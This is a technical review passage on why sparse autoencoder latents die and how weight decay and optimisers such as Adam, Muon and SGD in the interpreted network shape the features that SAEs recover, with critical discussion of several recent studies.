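Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses a sample of the data to set each latent's starting offset so that, in an SAE with m latents, each one initially fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, or 1 per cent if there are a million latents. About 10,000 latents are then active on an average input, and training gradually makes the SAE sparser. No latent starts dead, so the method avoids the loss of gradient rather than reviving latents after it happens.

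The recipe also penalises each silent latent in proportion to how far its response falls below its threshold. Like weight decay, this penalty acts when the latent isn't firing, but it pushes the latent towards activity. Although the coefficient is only 0.000003, Adam rescales the resulting gradient into nearly full-sized steps for a latent that has been silent for a long time, as it does with an L2 penalty. At the recipe's learning rate of 0.0002, changes to the offset alone would raise the latent's response by 1 in about 5,000 steps.

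Anthropic calls this penalty extremely helpful and considers the starting offsets important, but did not test every choice separately. The penalty can only make a latent fire again. It contains no information about which features the SAE lacks, so the latent must then learn a useful feature through the reconstruction loss.

### Keeping the encoder and decoder aligned

Tied initialisation lets the encoder and decoder drift apart later. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, prevent part of this drift by requiring eᵢ · dᵢ = 1 throughout. They train a free vector aᵢ in place of the encoder vector and calculate

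eᵢ = aᵢ + dᵢ(1 − aᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²

The second term adds just enough of the decoder vector to satisfy the constraint. The encoder can still respond to other directions, but an input of strength s along a unit-length decoder vector always contributes s to the latent's response. The constraint also makes the calculated encoder vector longer when the decoder vector shrinks, so weight decay could not steadily reduce the latent's gain to zero.

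The fraction of dead latents fell from about 20 per cent to near zero in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It also fell in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The equations don't guarantee that the constraint eliminates dead latents, although Brzozowski and Chung say it does so structurally. A sufficiently negative offset can still silence a latent, which then gets no gradient from the constraint.

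A more cautious reading is that latents die less often when they must detect and write the same direction. In support of this, fully tying the weights also reduced the fraction of dead latents, though it made reconstruction worse.

The constraint also affects the starting weights, and Brzozowski and Chung report no run that starts with the constraint and then removes it. They argue that because the improvement in cross-seed consistency appears early in training, it isn't merely due to initialisation. But better starting weights would also produce an early improvement.

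### Subject models whose activations have a large mean

Simon and colleagues used the same SAE recipe, including the auxiliary loss, on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 per cent were dead on AlphaFold3. The SAEs were TopK with 8,192 latents, and a latent counted as dead if it never fired on 100,000 held-out inputs. That window is much shorter than 10 million tokens, but the counts had levelled off by that point.

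They trace the difference to the mean of the activations. In some layers, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant on every input. With μ for the mean activation vector, a latent's response at the start of training, when its offsets are zero, is

eᵢ · x = eᵢ · μ + eᵢ · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input can make the latent fire. If it is very positive, the latent fires on almost every input and displaces other latents from the top k.

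Let σ be the vector of the entries' standard deviations, and γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. For randomly chosen encoder vectors, Simon and colleagues derive two approximate dead fractions before training:

never above zero: Φ(−4.26/γ)

never among the top 64 of 8,192: Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ)

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and 4.26 corresponds to 100,000 test inputs. At γ = 5, the formulas give 20 and 94 per cent. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, they give 39 and 98 per cent. About 98 per cent of the AlphaFold3 latents were dead at the start.

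Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the fraction of latents dead at the start was 0.82 when "dead" meant never rising above zero and 0.89 when it meant never reaching the top k. Raising γ in synthetic data also increased the dead fraction, which is evidence that the link is causal.

### Why training and the auxiliary loss do not repair this

Many latents that start out unable to reach the top k recover once the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean and reduce their own activations. In synthetic runs at γ = 20, this took about 200,000 steps. A latent whose response is always negative can recover only after the shared offset b absorbs the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze b, these latents never recovered. At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps, even when b was trained.

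The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues applies a ReLU to the latents, so it gives no gradient to those with negative responses. It still helps at moderate γ, where some live latents die because their activations shrink until they fall below zero. The loss gives latents that are close to zero enough gradient to stay positive. At high γ, most of the dead latents were below zero from the start, so the loss gives them no gradient.

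*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces that ReLU with a leaky version, which keeps a small slope below zero. In a synthetic check, latents that had received no auxiliary gradient received one after this change. This confirms that the ReLU was blocking the gradient, but not that the latents went on to learn anything useful.

Adam's step size limits how fast b can change. If Simon and colleagues used Adam, as Gao and colleagues did, each entry of b moves by about one learning rate per step. The highest learning rate Simon and colleagues tried on real data was 0.001, at which an entry can move by about 100 in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, mostly in a few entries. This would explain why b had absorbed less than 0.3 per cent of the mean after 100,000 steps.

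Simon and colleagues argue that the slow learning isn't an artefact of the optimiser, because it also occurs under SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount. But SignSGD limits the step size in the same way as Adam, so the comparison can't rule out that limit as a cause. Plain SGD would take larger steps when b is far from the mean, but a large mean also inflates the encoder's gradients, so SGD might need a much lower learning rate to remain stable. Raising the learning rate for b alone would be a useful test.

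Their results on the learning rate are hard to reconcile. On synthetic data with γ = 40 and no centring, more than 84 per cent of latents died at every learning rate except the highest. This fits the idea that b moves too slowly. They also write that a high learning rate can kill over 90 per cent of latents even after centring, but the caption of the plot they cite gives less than 6 per cent at every rate.

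A simpler remedy is to start b at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant term from every latent's response. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the fraction of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent without an auxiliary loss. On a middle layer of ESM3, another protein model, about 75 per cent of latents were dead after ordinary training, 25 per cent with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring. Since centring works before the first gradient step, its success is strong evidence that the constant term causes these dead latents.

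Centring activations on their mean can increase the number of dead latents, because a few extreme inputs can pull the mean far from the typical activation. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 58 to 92 per cent. Centring on the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers, reduced it to zero.

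A displaced mean can't explain every case in which large numbers of latents die. Gao and colleagues already initialised b to the geometric median, and the 90 per cent figure comes from GPT-2 small, where Simon and colleagues had little trouble with dead latents in SAEs of 8,192 latents. The much larger number of latents in Gao and colleagues' SAEs is a more likely cause. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so their explanation matters most for protein, vision and genomic models.

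### Activations that vary in only a few directions

On Evo1, a genomic model, 73 per cent of latents were still dead at the start even after centring. Four of the 4,096 principal components account for 99 per cent of the variance in its activations. The latents that happen to align with those components produce the largest responses on nearly every input, which keeps the others out of the top k.

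Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder version of this in language models. Attention outputs had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the full space, compared with about 90 per cent for the residual stream. Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective dimension had more dead latents. To reduce dead latents, they restricted the initial decoder vectors to the directions in which the activations vary most, and used a tied initialisation. In runs with three seeds, this sharply reduced the fraction of dead latents and improved reconstruction.

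Their largest improvement came from combining this initialisation with SparseAdam. Together they reduced dead latents from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent in an SAE with a million latents, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the data's geometry from that of the optimiser. SparseAdam leaves the average squared gradient unchanged while a latent is inactive, so an isolated activation of typical strength moves a weight by about one learning rate, compared with about 32 under ordinary Adam. A single bad gradient is then less likely to make the latent inactive again, though latents that rarely activate also learn more slowly.

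Whitening instead changes the data, by centring the activations, rotating them onto their principal components and rescaling each component to the same variance. When Simon and colleagues applied this rescaling gradually on Evo1, the fraction of latents dead at the start fell from 73 per cent to zero before the variances were fully equal. This supports their explanation for the remaining deaths. Their alternative, rescaling the original entries without rotating them, left 49 per cent dead because the entries remained correlated.

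Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whether whitening also gives better latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whitening raised the accuracy with which a single latent predicted labelled properties of text from about 0.75 to 0.81, in both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The reconstructions explained about four percentage points less of the variance.

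On two tests that delete latents to remove a concept, only the ReLU SAEs improved significantly. Whitening changes the scale on which the L1 penalty acts, so the same coefficient can produce a different L0. The ReLU comparison averages over coefficients, so some of its gains may come from a change in L0. TopK fixes the number of active latents, which makes its smaller gains easier to interpret.

Simon and colleagues attribute the better features to a reweighted reconstruction loss, in which directions with little variance count as much as the others. This can't explain Sarawatula and Klindt's result, because they undo the whitening before calculating reconstruction error. In their two-dimensional simulation, the sparsest solution matched the true features only after whitening, which suggests that the improvement comes from the objective.

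### Whether revived latents are interpretable

The best evidence that revived latents can be useful comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well. Centring raised the count from 73 to 127 in SAEs with 8,192 latents. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents detected 100, more than the uncentred SAE four times its size.

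Centring increased the number of live latents from about 1,400 to nearly all 8,192, but only about 5,000 scored above zero on their interpretability measure, which checks whether the inputs that activate a latent most strongly resemble each other. Rescaling every activation vector to a standard length instead reduced the dead fraction on ESM3 to about 20 per cent, but the resulting SAE detected fewer concepts than one trained on raw activations.

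An SAE can also have few dead latents because it is not sparse. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but more than 640 were active on an average input, ten times the target.

The evidence on whether aligned training makes latents more interpretable is indirect. Brzozowski and Chung found a correlation of 0.32 between eᵢ · dᵢ and automated interpretability scores in an ordinary SAE, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation. This doesn't show that forcing eᵢ · dᵢ to equal one makes a latent interpretable. In a test of removing misleading correlations from a classifier, aligned SAEs did better on Pythia at every sparsity level, but slightly worse on Gemma when L0 was about 110 or lower.

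Features can also differ in quality when almost every latent is alive. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with ones that score latents by cosine similarity. Without an auxiliary loss, 54 to 69 per cent of the ordinary latents died on Gemma-2-2B, compared with at most 0.1 per cent of the cosine-scored ones. The difference was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where 72 per cent of the cosine-scored latents died in one layer. With the auxiliary loss, at least 99 per cent of latents were alive in both designs and reconstruction was nearly equal, but the cosine-scored latents were 14.6 per cent better at predicting labelled properties of text.

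## Weight decay and the optimiser in the network being interpreted

In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments, an L2 penalty on the SAE's own weights removed most of its latents. Weight decay in the subject model may have the opposite effect. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (ICML 2026) trained 64 copies of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on traffic signs with varied training settings, and found that weight decay affected SAEs on these models more than any other setting. In a matched series of runs, the SAEs changed sharply from reusing the same few latents to using a diverse set as weight decay rose past about 0.01.

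With PyTorch's defaults, choosing Adam or AdamW could by itself determine whether a model is above or below the threshold. But the effect of a given weight decay coefficient depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training, so the threshold should vary with them.

### Other explanations for the threshold

Weight decay affects a classifier's accuracy, among other things. With too little decay, a classifier might memorise its training images and learn few features that apply to new ones. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on modular arithmetic moved sharply between memorising, generalising and collapsing as weight decay changed. If this also happened with the traffic signs, accuracy on new images should change near the same threshold. Comparing models with equal accuracy but different decay would show whether decay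 has an effect apart from its effect on accuracy.

Weight decay also tends to make a classifier less confident, which can raise loss recovered without improving the SAE. Suppose there are 40 kinds of sign, and replacing the activations with zeros makes a classifier give each kind equal probability. Two SAEs each cause their classifier to misread 10 per cent of images. If one classifier always prefers its answer by odds of about 7 to 1, its SAE recovers 94 per cent of the loss. If the other prefers its answer by 22,000 to 1, its SAE recovers 73 per cent, because each mistake adds more loss. Across the 64 models, better recovery in deep layers was correlated with more selective latents and fewer dead ones. Differences in confidence could account for part of that correlation, but they would not explain why the SAEs reused the same latents.

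The scale of the activations is a less likely explanation. If weight decay halves every activation, the squared error falls to a quarter but an L1 sparsity penalty falls only to a half, which has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient α. Strong decay in the subject model would therefore make an SAE use fewer latents, not more. With TopK, scale matters even less, because TopK selects the same latents whether the activations are large or small.

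A large constant component in the activations would fit the symptoms better, since it can put the same latents into the top k on almost every input. Under Simon and colleagues' formula for untrained SAEs, increasing γ (the size of the mean relative to the variation around it) from 1 to 2 raises the share of latents that never reach the top k from 3 to 61 per cent. If weak decay lets a few activation entries grow large and nearly constant, a gradual change in the subject model could look like a sharp threshold in the SAE. Centring the activations before training the SAE would test this explanation. If it is right, the difference between weak and strong decay should mostly disappear.

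### Correlated features and shared directions

Weight decay can also change how a network arranges features that tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with inputs that record which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Their network compresses each input x into m dimensions and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of word i is

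‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the direction that represents the word. The usual account of superposition treats the sum over other words as noise, which the ReLU and a negative offset have to filter out. But if words occur together, the sum can help. "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and in 81 per cent of held-out samples that contained "Beatles", the other words made its reconstruction more accurate.

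Sharing directions also requires smaller weights. Storing every word separately and filtering out the noise requires each wᵢ to have a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. Projecting the data onto its m main directions of variation requires squared weights that add up to only m, which is 800 in one of the paper's networks. Weight decay therefore favours the shared arrangement, provided a few directions capture most of the data.

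A linear network with two features shows what an SAE could lose. Suppose both features have strength 1 and usually occur together, while a fraction q of inputs contains exactly one of them. The network has room for both, no offsets and an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖². At the minimum, it preserves the difference between the features with a gain of

1 − λ/(2q)

or not at all if q is below λ/2. With λ = 0.01, the features merge completely if fewer than one input in 200 contains exactly one of them. An SAE trained on this network could not tell which feature was present, however well its own optimiser worked.

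Prieto and colleagues found that words with related meanings formed clusters when m was 200. The clusters were weaker at 800 but returned when the researchers set weight decay to 4. The evidence that decay caused this is mainly two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which readers have to judge by eye. A decay of 4 is 400 times the ViT-Tiny threshold. In PyTorch's AdamW, at their starting learning rate of 0.001, it would halve a weight with no other updates in about 170 steps. They also found clusters in a two-layer transformer with a decay of 0.05, but they report no version without decay.

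If weight decay makes features share directions, stronger decay should leave fewer features for an SAE to separate, which is the opposite of the ViT-Tiny result. *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2026) gives theoretical support for this sharing. It shows that at a stationary point of a loss with an L2 penalty, the weight matrices tend towards low rank, meaning that they use few independent directions. Because the result is for L2 penalties, it doesn't automatically apply to AdamW.

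Evidence from language models is closer to the ViT-Tiny result. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that more weight decay in pretraining made representations more linearly separable, so a linear classifier could distinguish categories more easily. An SAE's encoder also starts with a linear calculation, so it might benefit too.

Both effects could occur in the same network if strong decay sharpened broad categories and blurred the distinctions within them. Prieto and colleagues found that even poorly reconstructed words clustered by meaning. An SAE trained on such a network might have a clear latent for astronomy but none for a particular astronomical word. Prieto and colleagues suggest evaluating SAEs on their data, which could test this because the true features are known.

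### Features or individual examples

A subject model can also store individual training examples instead of features that apply to new data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), using the same kind of small network. Each input contained about 10 of 10,000 features, and the network had to compress it into two dimensions. They trained the network with AdamW for 50,000 full-batch steps, with a default weight decay of 0.01.

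With small training sets, the network placed the examples at the corners of a regular polygon, while the feature directions looked disordered. With large sets, it arranged five features in a pentagon and mostly ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, the loss on new data rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent. The rise was largest when weight decay was weak.

In an extension published with the study, Adam Jermyn tested whether weight decay affected when the network switched from storing examples to storing features. If storing examples required large weights, stronger decay should have made the network switch at a smaller training set size, but the switch point did not change. When Jermyn instead varied how often features occurred, the network switched once each feature had appeared about 10 times in the training set. This pattern was less clear in networks with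 more than two hidden dimensions.

Repeated examples could also displace features. In a training set of 30,000, an example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features the network would otherwise have learned. Duplicates in a subject model's training data might therefore keep it from learning a feature, which no SAE could then recover.

These results differ from those for modular arithmetic, where weight decay did control the move from memorising to generalising, so the toy network may be a poor guide to larger ones. They also suggest testing the latents from the ViT-Tiny study on new images. A diverse set of latents could represent particular training images instead of general properties of traffic signs, and such latents would respond much less reliably to new images.

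### Adam and the coordinate axes

The choice of optimiser can change the network being interpreted even without weight decay. In theory, the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, leaves the model's output unchanged. But in trained language models, a few coordinates have much larger activations than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, which rescales each coordinate's gradient separately.

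Caples and Neuhaus tested this by comparing optimisers. Special coordinates appeared in a transformer trained with Adam but not in one trained with SGD.

The path Adam takes depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), which points 18 degrees from the first axis. SGD steps directly against it. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it lies at 45 degrees to the axes. If we rotate the coordinates until the gradient lies along the first axis, which leaves the loss unchanged, Adam also steps directly against the gradient.

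*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses how optimisers respond to rotation in models that multiply two weight matrices. Rotating the coordinates does not change how gradient descent and Muon behave, but it does change how Adam behaves. Gradient descent also favours low-rank solutions when the starting weights are small, whereas Adam does not. Adam may benefit from the usual coordinates. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trained transformers less well after they randomly rotated the parameter space.

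The experiments show that Adam makes some coordinates unusual, but not that it aligns each feature with a coordinate. Such alignment alone should not stop an SAE from learning a feature, because the SAE's encoder and decoder vectors can point in any direction. Adam could still indirectly cause dead latents in the SAE if the unusually large coordinates it produces are also nearly constant.

### Muon and gradient descent on the same data

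Muon gives every pattern in a weight matrix's gradient the same strength, so a subject model trained with it might learn weak features sooner than one trained with SGD. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) begins with theory for networks without ReLUs. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, and each takes a time proportional to √s. With two patterns of strengths 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, whereas the simplified Muon learns the weak one in a third of the time it needs for the strong one.

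To see whether this affects a nonlinear network, they trained classifiers on handwritten digits and added a bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. They then tested the classifiers on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD relied more on the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The Muon network was also trained with a weight decay of 0.1, and the description of the experiment mentions none for SGD, so the update rule may not be the only difference.

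A linear classifier could decode both the handwriting and the pixel from the last hidden layer of each network, so neither had lost a feature. But if the cue that a network relies on less also has a weaker effect on its activations, an SAE's L1 penalty might remove the latent for that cue. SAEs trained with the same settings could then learn a latent for the pixel in only one of the two networks.

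In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used each optimiser to train a network with seven input sources and seven output destinations connected through a shared hidden layer. Each source used its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, but the correct output for a given number was always the same. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairs of source and destination. With SGD, the network also worked on the other 35 pairs, and its hidden layer used about four directions, as many as the task needs. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly but failed on the rest, and its hidden layer used many more directions. An SAE might find a single feature for the number 3 in the SGD-trained network and several source-specific ones in the Muon-trained network.

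SGD had a similar advantage in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. The model was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and it also learned steps of −2 with SGD, but not with Muon, Adam or AdamW. Giving Muon a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 did not help.

This advantage disappeared when the researchers switched from squared error to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added the feed-forward layers that most transformers have. Language models usually use all three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that SGD would produce better features in them.

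### Adding an SAE to the subject model's loss

Researchers can also train a subject model to suit an SAE. In one experiment, posted to an online forum, researchers trained a four-layer version of GPT-2 to predict the next character of Shakespeare's works, with SAEs before and after every layer. They included the SAEs' reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties in the model's loss. After training, they discarded those SAEs and trained new ones on the finished model, so that the results would reflect changes in the model itself.

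They compared ten such models with ten ordinary ones. At an L0 of about 50, replacing activations with the new SAEs' reconstructions usually harmed the specially trained models less than the ordinary ones, though the benefit was unreliable at one layer. The specially trained models also predicted text slightly better, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting to a small dataset.

The experiment measured sparsity and prediction loss, not interpretability. A model could improve on both by merging features that often occur together. The researchers acknowledged this and said they had seen no sign of it in the features they examined, but they had no list of true features to check them against.

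A different extra loss had no such benefit in image models. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) describes classifiers trained with a loss that encourages neighbouring neurons to respond alike. On a selectivity score where higher is better, SAE latents averaged 0.021 without this loss, 0.021 with a weak version and 0.026 with a strong one, using three seeds per setting. No latent scored above 0.5 in any setting. All the classifiers used a weight decay of 0.05, five times the ViT-Tiny threshold of 0.01, so exceeding that threshold does not guarantee selective latents. The networks and measures differ too much for a closer comparison.

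### The optimiser or the data

Features may merge or go missing because the optimiser failed or because the network learned real patterns in its data. The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from Prieto and colleagues' work on the months of the year. Their network arranges the twelve months in a ring, in calendar order, and the same ring appears when they apply principal component analysis directly to the word data, before training any network. The months overlap in the network's hidden layer, yet a linear decoder can still recover them almost perfectly. The overlap is therefore an efficient way to store words that occur together, rather than an optimisation failure. Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features merge in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

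The strongest evidence that the optimiser matters comes from the network with seven sources and destinations. SGD and the simplified Muon used the same data and architecture and both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but they found different solutions. The objective favoured neither solution by the loss-comparison test used on synthetic data, so the optimiser determined which one the network learned.

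These two results are compatible, and some experiments show both influences at once. SGD relied on the handwriting more successfully than Muon did when the misleading pixels were weak, but Muon did better when they were bright, so neither optimiser was better in general. Prieto and colleagues likewise changed the arrangement of words by changing only the weight decay, even though the correlations in the data determined which words could share directions.

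Features can also be missing because the SAE failed to recover them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that latents in synthetic experiments became more selective as the true features became rarer. When features were less rare, weighting parts of the reconstruction error differently improved recovery without changing the features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in the activations, so switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others. Weight decay in the ViT-Tiny models might have created new features or rearranged existing ones into a form that suited the SAE. Training a second SAE design on the same 64 models would help distinguish these possibilities, because it might reveal features that were already present under weak decay.
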